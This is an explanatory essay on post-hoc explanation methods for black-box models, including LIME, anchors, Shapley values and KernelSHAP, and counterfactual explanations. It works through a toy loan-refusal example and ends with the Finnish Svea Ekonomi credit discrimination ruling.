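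SHAP looks much better on the first two models, but for those the researchers used a version that computes its results from the trees themselves and so is not model-agnostic. On the neural network they used KernelSHAP, a regression closely related to LIME that weights the copies differently, and LIME did slightly better. SHAP also gave every feature a value of zero in some XGBoost cases, and explanations that are all zeros are bound to be stable. The data set had only 253 records, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

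Researchers have responded with many variants of LIME. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers versions that aim for consistency over time, draw on global information about the model, allow for local non-linearity or divide images into better patches. LIME users now have to choose a variant as well as a width, a number of bins and a number of samples. A lender that makes these choices after seeing the results could pick the explanation it likes best.

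More computing power allows more samples but doesn't make the altered copies realistic. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applied LIME and related methods to language-based models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Querying 512 copies of an input took only 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. But deleting or masking words produces text unlike the training data, and a model may behave erratically on it. Tabular data has a similar problem because LIME's standard software varies each numerical feature independently, even when the features are strongly correlated. Part of an explanation may therefore describe how the model treats applicants who could not exist.

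### Anchors

A reader of a LIME explanation also has to guess which other cases it applies to. If she sees a positive weight on "not" for a review that contains "not bad", she may expect the same effect in reviews that contain "not good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call this problem unclear coverage. They instead propose a rule, called an anchor, whose conditions define where it applies. The case being explained meets these conditions, and when they hold, the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the other features are. For this review, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad".

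Two quantities describe a rule A for a case x. Let z be a random perturbed case:

Precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A

Coverage(A) = probability that z meets A

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The method selects the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage. Precision usually has to be estimated from samples, so the method guarantees only that the rule reaches the threshold with high probability.

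The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every case. It tries adding each condition that the case being explained meets, keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule qualifies as an anchor. For the loan refusal, with all eight records equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 0.25 because the lender refuses two of the eight. "Low income" and "missed payment" each have a precision of 0.50, while "under a year in job" stays at 0.25. The search picks low income or the missed payment first and adds the other next. "Low income and a missed payment" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. Adding time in the job would halve the coverage without improving the precision.

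This explains the refusal better than any row of LIME weights because it gives the combination, leaves out the irrelevant feature and specifies exactly who else it applies to. But an anchor gives only sufficient conditions, so the applicant can't tell from it alone what would happen if she had no missed payment. The model could have other rules that would also lead to a refusal.

Anchors also depend on which cases count as similar. Suppose the perturbed cases came from the lender's real applicants, and 95% of those with a low income had also missed a payment. "Low income" alone would then have a precision of 0.95 and count as an anchor. The method would prefer it to the two-part rule because it has greater coverage. Applicants with a low income and a clean record would read that their income is enough for a rejection, although the lender approves all of them.

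*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes how the standard anchors software simplifies the search by looking for the shortest qualifying rule, since short rules tend to cover more cases. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), the forerunner of anchors, also looked for the shortest rule. For text, *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that finding the shortest rule is equivalent to finding the one that covers the most cases, because of how the method draws its samples. The sampling is slow, so *MAnchors* (2025) proposes storing rules and adapting them to new cases.

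*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports that every anchor in its tests exceeded the 0.95 threshold. Coverage was relatively high for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex model. This is expected, because a more complex model has fewer large regions where a short rule holds, so the rules remain accurate but apply to fewer people.

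Ribeiro and colleagues also computed anchors for a model trained on loans from the website Lending Club. One rule was that the model predicts "bad loan" for a credit score of 649 or less. A precision of 0.95 means that the model gives the same prediction for at least 95% of such borrowers. It doesn't mean that 95% of them fail to repay, because the model may be wrong about many. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black. Like the explanation that revealed the snow, this anchor exposed a bad basis for the model's predictions, and the researchers concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

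### Surrogates for a whole model

Surrogates can also be global. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan, for example, grows decision trees that imitate neural networks. Trepan can generate new cases for the network to label, so it doesn't run out of examples in the deeper branches the way a tree grown from a fixed dataset would.

A tree fitted to the eight loan decisions first splits on whether the applicant's income is low. It predicts refusal if her income is low and she has missed a payment, and approval otherwise. This small tree matches every decision the lender makes, and it would show a regulator the pattern that a list of weights obscures. It leaves out time in the job, so it does not reproduce the scores exactly.

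A tree small enough to read will usually misrepresent a larger model in some cases. Ribeiro and colleagues object that readers cannot tell which cases these are, and so draw false conclusions about them. To give a global view, they instead show people a small set of LIME explanations, using the LIME paper's method for selecting explanations that together cover the features that matter in many cases.

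An overall rate of agreement does little to answer the objection. Even the least accurate of Trepan's trees agreed with its network in about six test cases out of seven, but a reader could not tell in which cases they disagreed. In the loan example, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the lender on six of the eight possible records, or 75%, but it is wrong on both of the records that the lender refuses.

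## Shapley values as shares of a decision

LIME's weights depend on a kernel width that has no obviously correct setting, and they need not add up to the score they explain. Shapley values, which come from game theory, need no kernel width. They divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among her features, so they always add up to that gap. Supporters also cite a sound proof that no other division satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen the reference, and a different reference can change which feature looks like the main reason for a refusal.

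### Dividing a joint gain

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how much each player should expect from a game in which people gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrated his answer with two players, one who owns a right glove and one who owns a left glove. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless, so each player could claim that the whole dollar depends on her. Shapley's answer gives them 50 cents each.

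The players are assumed to arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player gets credit for whatever she adds to what the group can earn, and her value is her average credit over all the orders. Suppose a third player joins with another left glove. The owner of the right glove now adds $1 unless she arrives first, so her value is two-thirds of a dollar, and the owners of the left gloves get one-sixth each. Under perfect competition, the price of left gloves would fall to zero because they outnumber right gloves.

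Formally, a function v gives the amount v(S) that each group S of players can earn without the others. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what i adds by joining S. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one other player, and 1/3 when S contains both.

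Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies a few conditions, or axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people play two games, each person's value in the two games combined is the sum of her values in each.

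### Features as players

Statisticians used Shapley values to divide a regression model's overall explanatory power among its variables well before anyone used them to explain single decisions, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) later applied them to single decisions. The features of one case become the players, and the model's output for that case becomes the amount to divide.

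Two glove owners can trade without the third, so v(S) is a fact about what they could earn. The analogy is incomplete because a lending model usually can't score a partial record. Someone has to decide what the model would output given only the applicant's income, and this decision defines the value function. The Shapley axioms don't help with the decision because they take v as given.

The simplest value function fills in the unknown features from a single reference case, the baseline. Here the baseline is an applicant with none of the three risk factors, who scores 0.10. The refused applicant scores 0.80, which leaves 0.70 to divide among the factors. Time in the job adds 0.10 wherever it comes in the order. If low income is added before the missed payment, income raises the score by 0.20 and the missed payment raises it by 0.40. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds nothing and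 income adds 0.60. Averaging over the orders, which are equally likely, gives shares of 0.40 for low income, 0.20 for the missed payment and 0.10 for time in the job.

These add up to 0.70, whereas the falls from removing her features one at a time added up to 1.10. The formula has split the interaction between income and missed payments equally between the two features, just as it split the dollar between the two glove owners. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) argue in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* that the method has an advantage over its rivals because it changes every subset of the features and so accounts for interactions and redundancies.

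### One refusal, two main reasons

SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the single baseline with a population. Its value function is the average score of everyone who shares the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, X is a random member of the population, and x_S are the applicant's values of the features in S. When S is empty, v is the average score of the population.

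Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have a low income, a fifth have missed a payment and half have spent under a year in their job, and that these facts are independent. The average score is then 0.29. Learning that the applicant has a low income raises the expected score to 0.43, a rise of 0.14. If we already know about the missed payment, learning her income raises it from 0.45 to 0.75, a rise of 0.30. The two rises average 0.22. For the missed payment, the rises are 0.16 and 0.32, which average 0.24.

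The missed payment has overtaken income as the main reason, although the model and the applicant are the same as before. Half of all applicants have a low income, so the average score already contains much of its effect. Missed payments are rarer, and hers sets her further apart from the average. Other reference cases produce larger swings:

| Reference | Reference score | Low income | Missed payment | Under a year in job |
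|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Population average | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Approved applicant with a low income, no missed payment and a new job | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Approved applicant with a missed payment, a new job and no low income | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Like LIME's weights, the shares change if they explain the decision instead of the score. Income and the missed payment then get 0.50 each when the baseline is the applicant with none of the three risk factors. When the baseline is the population, income gets 0.30 and the missed payment gets 0.60. Time in the job gets zero in both cases.

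The right reference depends on what the applicant is asking. Kumar and colleagues read a set of SHAP values as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", or why the model gave this score rather than the average. They object that the average may not be a score anyone would expect. In the loan model the average is 0.29, which no applicant can score. A refused applicant probably wants to know why she was refused when other people were approved, so an approved applicant is a more natural reference. But the last two rows of the table both use an approved applicant, and each attributes the entire difference in score to a different feature. A lender that has to give one main reason could therefore choose the reason first and then pick a reference that produces it, without making any error in the arithmetic.

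### How KernelSHAP estimates the shares

Three features form eight groups, and each additional feature doubles that number, so the 130-odd factors of COMPAS would form more than 10³⁹ groups. If the reference is a population, each group also requires an average over many records. Exact calculation is therefore infeasible for most models that an outsider can only query.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled instead. One way to sample is to draw some orders at random and average what each feature adds. But a small sample can be misleading. In the loan example with the all-zero baseline, there is a one-in-eight chance that income comes before the missed payment in all three of three random orders. The estimated shares would then be 0.20 for income and 0.40 for the missed payment, the reverse of the true shares.

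KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee designed to need fewer queries, turns the calculation into a regression like LIME's. It works as follows:

1. Draw copies of the case in which some features are switched on and the rest are switched off.
2. Fill in the switched-off features from reference records and record the model's average output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends only on how many of its features are on.
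4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, forcing it to match the reference score when every feature is off and the applicant's score when every feature is on.

The coefficients of the linear model estimate the Shapley values. For a copy with k of M features switched on, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original. KernelSHAP gives high weights at both ends, to copies that keep nearly everything and to copies that keep almost nothing. With fifteen features, a copy with one feature on gets about 1,700 times the weight of a copy with seven on. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing copies with probabilities proportional to these weights, and then fitting without weights, solves the same problem.

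With the three loan features, all six intermediate copies have the same weight, and the regression returns shares of exactly 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. But the linear model approximates the lender's model poorly. For an applicant whose only risk factor is a low income, it predicts 0.50, while the lender's model gives 0.30. The two models are guaranteed to match only at the reference score and at the score of the applicant being explained.

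*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared the regression with sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other only three of its hundred. The regression was much more accurate for the same number of queries. This is a good reason to use it for computing Shapley values, but it has no bearing on whether they are the right thing to compute.

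### Decisions by language models

Even a few hundred queries are expensive when the black box is a large language model whose provider charges for each one. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out that by default SHAP makes 500 extra calls to explain one answer, and LIME makes 5,000. Their method makes no extra calls because it learns from answers the model has already given.

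The researchers compared their own method with SHAP and LIME on a language model trained to predict the outcome of judicial appeals from the text of the judgment. Annotators had marked the passages they considered important. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators and random scores got 0.47, SHAP reached 0.74, LIME 0.62 and the researchers' method 0.77. The annotators were marking what mattered to the case, so if the model relied on a bad shortcut, a faithful explanation would have agreed with them less.

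Delaunay avoided this problem by planting rules with known triggers in 86 test cases for language models that choose from fixed options. KernelSHAP did poorly when either of two triggers was enough to produce the answer. Once the first trigger has pushed the probability to 0.99, the second can add at most 0.01, however strongly the model responds to it. Delaunay therefore also ran KernelSHAP on the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. On that scale, a rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 becomes a rise from 4.6 to 9.2.

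The change required no extra queries, and KernelSHAP then recovered between 89.3% and 100% of the planted either-or interactions, compared with between 57.1% and 82.1% before. When a rule needed both triggers, the two scales did about equally well. This is better evidence than agreement with annotators, but it comes from artificial rules. It also shows that the output scale is another choice someone has to make before the shares mean anything.

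### Features that the model ignores

So far the applicants' features have been independent of one another, but in real data they rarely are. Suppose the lender's file also records whether an applicant lives in a certain neighbourhood. The model never uses this fact, but everyone in the neighbourhood has a low income and nobody outside it does. Should living there get a share of the refusal?

Under SHAP's definition it does. Learning where the applicant lives reveals her income, so the expected score rises from 0.29 to 0.43 exactly as if the income itself had become known. The shares come out at 0.097 for low income, 0.097 for the neighbourhood, 0.267 for the missed payment and 0.05 for time in the job. This kind of value function is called conditional, because it averages over people who really share the known facts. An interventional value function breaks the link between features. It keeps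 the applicant's known values and draws the unknown ones from the population as if the two had nothing to do with each other:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Under this definition the neighbourhood gets zero, because changing it never changes the score, and the other shares return to 0.22, 0.24 and 0.05.

Kumar and colleagues cite some researchers who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use, and others who want such credit because it can expose a proxy. If ethnicity is missing from a model but closely tied to a feature the model uses, an auditor may well want ethnicity to show up in the results. The interventional share describes what the lender's model does with a record, and the conditional share describes what a fact reveals about the likely score, so the two are better treated as answers to different questions. An applicant who asks whether the lender used her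 address against her should get the interventional answer, which is no.

Conditional shares also depend on which features the analyst includes. Deleting the neighbourhood would raise the share of low income from 0.097 to 0.22 without any change to the model or the applicant. Kumar and colleagues work through the general case of a duplicated feature and warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different numbers for this reason. They discuss a proposed remedy that counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If low income determines where people live, the neighbourhood's share then falls to zero. But this remedy requires knowing which feature is the cause, and querying the model cannot establish that.

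Computing interventional shares requires less knowledge of the population, but, like LIME's weights, the shares can depend on how the model treats people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic records but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP submits.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but KernelSHAP estimates them by assuming that the features are independent, so in practice it produces interventional shares. If a lender reports only "SHAP values", readers can't tell which kind of share it computed.

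*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses Shapley values to compare whole groups of people. A second model predicts each person's group, such as gender, from the shares in that person's explanation. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model's decisions rest on different factors for different groups, which can happen even when both groups have the same approval rate. But if low incomes are more common in one group, the second model can use the shares for income to predict who belongs to it, even when the lender treats equal incomes equally. The shares can't be used to determine whether the lender may rely on income in that situation.

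### Do the axioms make the shares correct?

Karimi (2026) writes in *Position* that researchers turned to axioms because they had no correct explanations to check their methods against, and that methods with appealing axioms later failed basic sanity checks. Karimi argues that the true causal model of whatever people want explained is a correct standard. The loan example suggests that this standard would not settle which attributions are correct, because even the full formula does not determine how to split the interaction's 0.40.

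Additivity is the axiom critics find hardest to justify. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without additivity, a lender could, for instance, divide the 0.70 equally among all the features that have any effect, giving each 0.233. This division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, and it makes time in the job as important as low income.

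Lundberg and Lee's proof avoids this complaint by replacing additivity with a condition they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's share must not fall. Equal division violates consistency. If the lender dropped the separate 0.20 for low income, there would be only 0.50 to divide, and the share for time in the job would fall from 0.233 to 0.167, even though time in the job would still add 0.10 to every applicant's score. Consistency is much easier to accept than additivity and leads to the same formula, so the complaint about additivity seems fairly weak.

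A more serious problem is that the uniqueness proof holds for one value function at a time. The Shapley values in every row of the table of references satisfy all the axioms, including those in the two rows that attribute the decision to entirely different features.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two invented situations. In one, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and together won $5, because the payout equalled the best individual score. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other methods tested. This is some evidence that Shapley shares match what people ordinarily consider fair credit. But the participants understood the whole game before they divided the credit. Someone who receives only the shares has to infer the rules from them, and many different games have the same shares.

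Averaging over every order also brings in comparisons that have little to do with the applicant. Her missed payment gets 0.20 against the all-zero baseline because it adds 0.40 for people with a low income and nothing for everyone else. She has a low income, so it is hard to see why the zero for everyone else should count in explaining her refusal. Kumar and colleagues similarly object that people usually explain an event by selecting the contrast that matters, and that it isn't clear that an average of all possible contrasts is a sensible summary.

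Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the decision and contains no unnecessary condition. Such a rule resembles an anchor with a precision of 1. They show that an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero share and a relevant one can get zero, sometimes both in the same case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no inputs, there are functions whose Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

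A variation on the loan example shows how this happens. Suppose the lender refused everyone with a low income and a missed payment, and also everyone without a low income who had spent under a year in their job. An applicant has a low income, a missed payment and ten years in her job. Her income and missed payment guarantee her refusal, so her time in the job is irrelevant. With the same population as before, the shares of the refusal are 0.175 for low income, 0.60 for the missed payment and −0.125 for time in the job. If four-fifths of applicants had spent under a year in their jobs instead of half, low income would get 0.10 and time in the job −0.20, so the irrelevant feature's share would be twice as large in magnitude as that of low income, which is relevant.

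Her long service gets a share because the calculation includes groups in which her income is unknown. Her income could then be higher, in which case ten years in the job would make a refusal less likely. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the mistake to including such groups, because some sets of features should not count in an explanation, even though every coalition of players is acceptable in an ordinary game. It concludes that any tool based on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed.

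A defender of SHAP can reply that −0.125 is correct under Lundberg and Lee's definition, which measures how the expected output changes as facts about the applicant become known. They never defined a share as membership of a rule that guarantees the decision. On this view, the counterexamples show that "important" has two meanings, not an error in the mathematics. The reply seems right, and "fundamentally flawed" is too strong a verdict for an analyst who wants to know how one applicant differs from a population. But a refused applicant who asks for the reasons is probably not thinking of expected outputs. The critics' standard is closer to what she would ordinarily call a reason, and a list that includes her ten years of service would mislead her about why she was refused.

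Huang and Marques-Silva propose a replacement measure that respects relevance and that they expect to be efficient for some models, such as decision trees. It is less promising for a black box, because a rule counts under their standard only if it holds for every possible record, and an outsider usually cannot check that.

### Shares and changes

Removing a feature with a positive share can raise the score, although people also tend to read a share as the amount by which the score would fall without the feature. In the second of Lundberg and Lee's invented situations, a sickness score is 5 when a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 when she has both, and 0 when she has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley shares are 1 for the fever and 1 for the cough, yet curing the cough would raise her score from 2 to 5.

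Kumar and colleagues give a version with a single feature, where a person's value is already the best possible and has a large positive share. She might conclude from the share that she should increase the value further, which would worsen her score.

Reading the loan applicant's shares this way leads to the same mistake as a wide-kernel LIME explanation. Subtracting the missed payment's share from her score gives 0.60 with the all-zero baseline and 0.56 with the population average. Both scores are above the cutoff for denial, but the model would approve her without the missed payment.

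## Counterfactual explanations

LIME weights and Shapley shares can mislead the applicant about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake because it describes what the model does with a changed record. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In its example, a lender tells a man that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that he would have got it with an income of £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes the record as little as possible.

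Wachter and colleagues claim that counterfactual explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted that such explanations can help a company meet its duty to explain automated decisions.

The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes partly from the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose someone trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, and would stop trusting her if she turned out to be a Leo. Her star sign explains the trust, even though it is a bad reason for it. Wachter and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, even if the belief is false.

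### Finding the smallest change

The search for a counterfactual trades off two costs, one for missing the desired output and one for changing the record. With x for the original record, x′ for the changed one, f for the model and y′ for the desired output, it looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here d measures distance, and λ sets the penalty for missing the target output y′. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

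For the loan, let f be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, let the desired output be 0, and let each changed feature add 1 to the distance:

| Change to her record | Score | Decision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Refuse | λ |
| A year or more in her job | 0.70 | Refuse | λ + 1 |
| Adequate income | 0.20 | Approve | 1 |
| No missed payment | 0.40 | Approve | 1 |
| Adequate income and no missed payment | 0.20 | Approve | 2 |

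Leaving the record unchanged gives the lowest loss while λ is below 1. Once λ exceeds 1, adequate income and a clean payment record tie for the lowest loss.

A single query confirms that a counterfactual is true of the model, so the applicant doesn't have to rely on a surrogate that may be unfaithful. Showing that no smaller change would change the decision takes more queries. With 130 yes/no features, there are 130 single changes to try and 8,385 pairs.

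Despite the title of their paper, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", Wachter and colleagues used more than query access in their experiments. They searched for counterfactuals with ADAM, an optimiser that follows the slope of the model's output, and calculating that slope normally requires access to the model's internals. The lender's software therefore needs this access, even though the person receiving the explanation does not. An outsider can search by trial and error instead, which is easy with three features but slow with many.

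The choice of distance has a large effect on the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance by squared differences in the raw numbers, the counterfactual raised this student's grade-point average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. This measure treated a five-point rise in grade-point average as equal to a five-point rise in exam score, although exam scores vary far more.

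Their recommended distance corrects for this by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The student's grade-point average then stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. Summing absolute rather than squared differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation fits into a short sentence.

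A counterfactual can be close to the original record and still describe a case that could not exist. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers solve nearly the same problem when they look for the smallest change to a photograph that changes the classifier's label. The changes they find are often too small for people to see. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real photographs, and they don't consider counterfactuals reliable for images yet.

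### Two true explanations of one refusal

The lender can truthfully write either "With an adequate income, you would have got the loan" or "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan." Neither sentence alone reveals that the low income and the missed payment were both necessary for the refusal. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. An applicant who receives only the first sentence could easily think a higher income is necessary, even though the lender regularly approves people with low incomes.

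Rescaling the features breaks the tie, but the result then depends on the population rather than on her. In one of their tests, Wachter and colleagues divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation. In the population used for the Shapley values, half of the applicants have a low income and a fifth have missed a payment, so the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4. Changing her income gives a distance of 1/0.5 = 2 and removing the missed payment gives 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the search returns the change in income. If the two frequencies were swapped, it would return the missed payment. The distance they recommend can't be computed here, because it divides by each feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes/no feature that only a fifth of people have.

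The choice matters a great deal if the missed payment was a bank's clerical error. An applicant who reads only about her income has no reason to check her payment record, and may spend a year looking for better-paid work. Wachter and colleagues see checking for such errors as a major use of counterfactuals, since a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and nobody can verify them all. But a counterfactual directs the applicant only to the items it mentions.

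Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A lender that expects a challenge has a reason to choose whichever explanation is hardest to contest. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal transparency in such situations, because the provider has so many to choose from. I would put it less strongly for counterfactuals, 

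since even a self-serving lender has to give the applicant one true statement that she can check. But she has no way of knowing which other true statements it left out.

### Explanation and recourse

"Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" explains the refusal, but the applicant cannot go back and make the payment on time. Recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision, requires information that an explanation does not.

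The lender's model counts only payments missed in the past year. If the applicant keeps her job and pays on time for twelve months, her record will no longer show a missed payment or a short time in the job, and she will score 0.30. This advice is useful, but she could not get it from the counterfactual, which gives a score of 0.40 because it holds her time in the job fixed. She would need to know how her record changes over time.

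Actions can also change several features at once. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a borrower who could raise his income by changing jobs or by waiting for a raise. Suppose the invented lender used a stricter cutoff of 0.15 and refused someone with a low income, a missed payment and ten years in her job, who scores 0.70. It could truthfully tell her that with an adequate income she would have scored 0.10 and got the loan. A raise from her current employer would get her the loan, but if she moves to a better-paid job, her short time there will leave her with a score of 0.20 and she will be refused again.

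Advising her correctly therefore takes a causal model of how her actions would affect her income, her time in the job and everything else the lender records. Karimi and colleagues argued for this in 2020 and 2021. The later paper describes the standard calculation, which comes from research on causality. It infers the background facts about a person from what is known about her, makes the proposed change, and works out what follows. For the borrower with ten years of service, the missed payment stays and the job changes, which leads to a higher income and a shorter time in the job. The lender's model then evaluates the new record.

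Karimi seems right to insist on a causal model for recourse, but not for the narrower question of how the lender's model would treat a different record, which we can answer directly by querying the model.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They reason that an error in one entry of a person's file usually doesn't cause errors in the others, so it makes sense to change entries independently when checking a file. They also think companies would find it extremely hard to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. The first reason is good, but it supports using counterfactuals to contest decisions, not to plan a change of career. They acknowledge that changing jobs may alter other variables and make a counterfactual less useful as a guide.

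Advice also goes out of date when the lender retrains its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for an applicant who received a counterfactual, or agree by contract to approve her if she meets its terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe Wachter and colleagues as wanting the law to treat counterfactuals as promises, which goes further than this voluntary arrangement. Either version would protect an applicant who spends a year following the lender's advice. But in a recession, it could also oblige the lender to make loans that it now has good evidence people will not repay, so a lender would probably want the period to be short.

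### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that training data can show which changes are comparable. One lender's data might make a $5,000 raise equivalent to an extra year in a job, while a competitor's data makes it $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the same job would also get her the loan, she would do better to wait. Waiting would be the worse choice for someone who needs the money now and has a better job offer.

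Counterfactuals also tend not to account for a person's goals beyond getting the loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who wants a new job for its health insurance, but learns after being refused credit that he should stay longer in his current one. A short explanation can also omit factors he must not change. If the lender tells him to raise his income and reduce his debt, he may change jobs to do so, without knowing that time in the job counts.

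The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in one direction and gives yes-or-no outcomes. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so an applicant who waits too long can overshoot her target. Real lenders also set interest rates. A counterfactual that would get someone a loan at a high rate may not help her get a low one, and she may not realise that a low rate was possible. The lender has to choose which rate the explanation aims for, and could choose the most profitable.

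Wachter and colleagues had already proposed giving people several different counterfactuals, and Barocas and colleagues consider this one of the more promising replies. A loan applicant knows whether she can change jobs or wait a year, so she can choose among several options herself. To choose well for her, the lender would have to find out about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for companies that explain decisions, and think these companies should at least disclose how they generate their explanations.

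Interactive tools let people explore counterfactuals beyond a fixed set. Credit Karma, a consumer finance company, offers a simulator where people can try out changes and see an estimated credit score. Such a tool gives the applicant limited query access and lets her, rather than the lender, choose the counterfactuals. It doesn't solve the causal problem, because she still has to work out which inputs a new job would change.

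Both replies reveal more of the model, which companies may resist. In the loan example, if no risk factor ever helps an applicant, the refusal and the two counterfactuals are enough to work out seven of the eight possible decisions. The exception is the decision for someone with a low income, a missed payment and a longer time in her job. A real model has far more possible inputs, so a few counterfactuals would reveal much less of it. Wachter and colleagues think reasonable limits on their number would protect trade secrets, but Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will give people much freedom to explore.

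Looking for changes people can make has a more serious drawback when the aim is to check whether a decision was fair. The features that counted most against someone may be ones she cannot change, such as her race. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual about another feature could mislead her into believing the outcome was under her control.

### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015, a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first replied that its decision required no justification, then said it had relied on a statistical credit score. The man had no record of payment defaults, and the company had not checked his income or finances. His score came from his age, sex, mother tongue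 and place of residence. Men default more often than women, so the system gave them fewer points, and it gave Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers. If he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker, he would have got the loan.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018, the tribunal found that the practice was multiple discrimination and prohibited the company from repeating it, backing the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company complained that no outside body should define its credit criteria but did not appeal.

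These counterfactuals gave the man no recourse, since he could not change his mother tongue to get a loan. They were valuable because they showed that the refusal depended on grounds that could not justify it. A lender that looked only for changes he could make might have advised him to move to a town, if that would have been enough to get the loan, and he would not have learned that his sex affected the decision.

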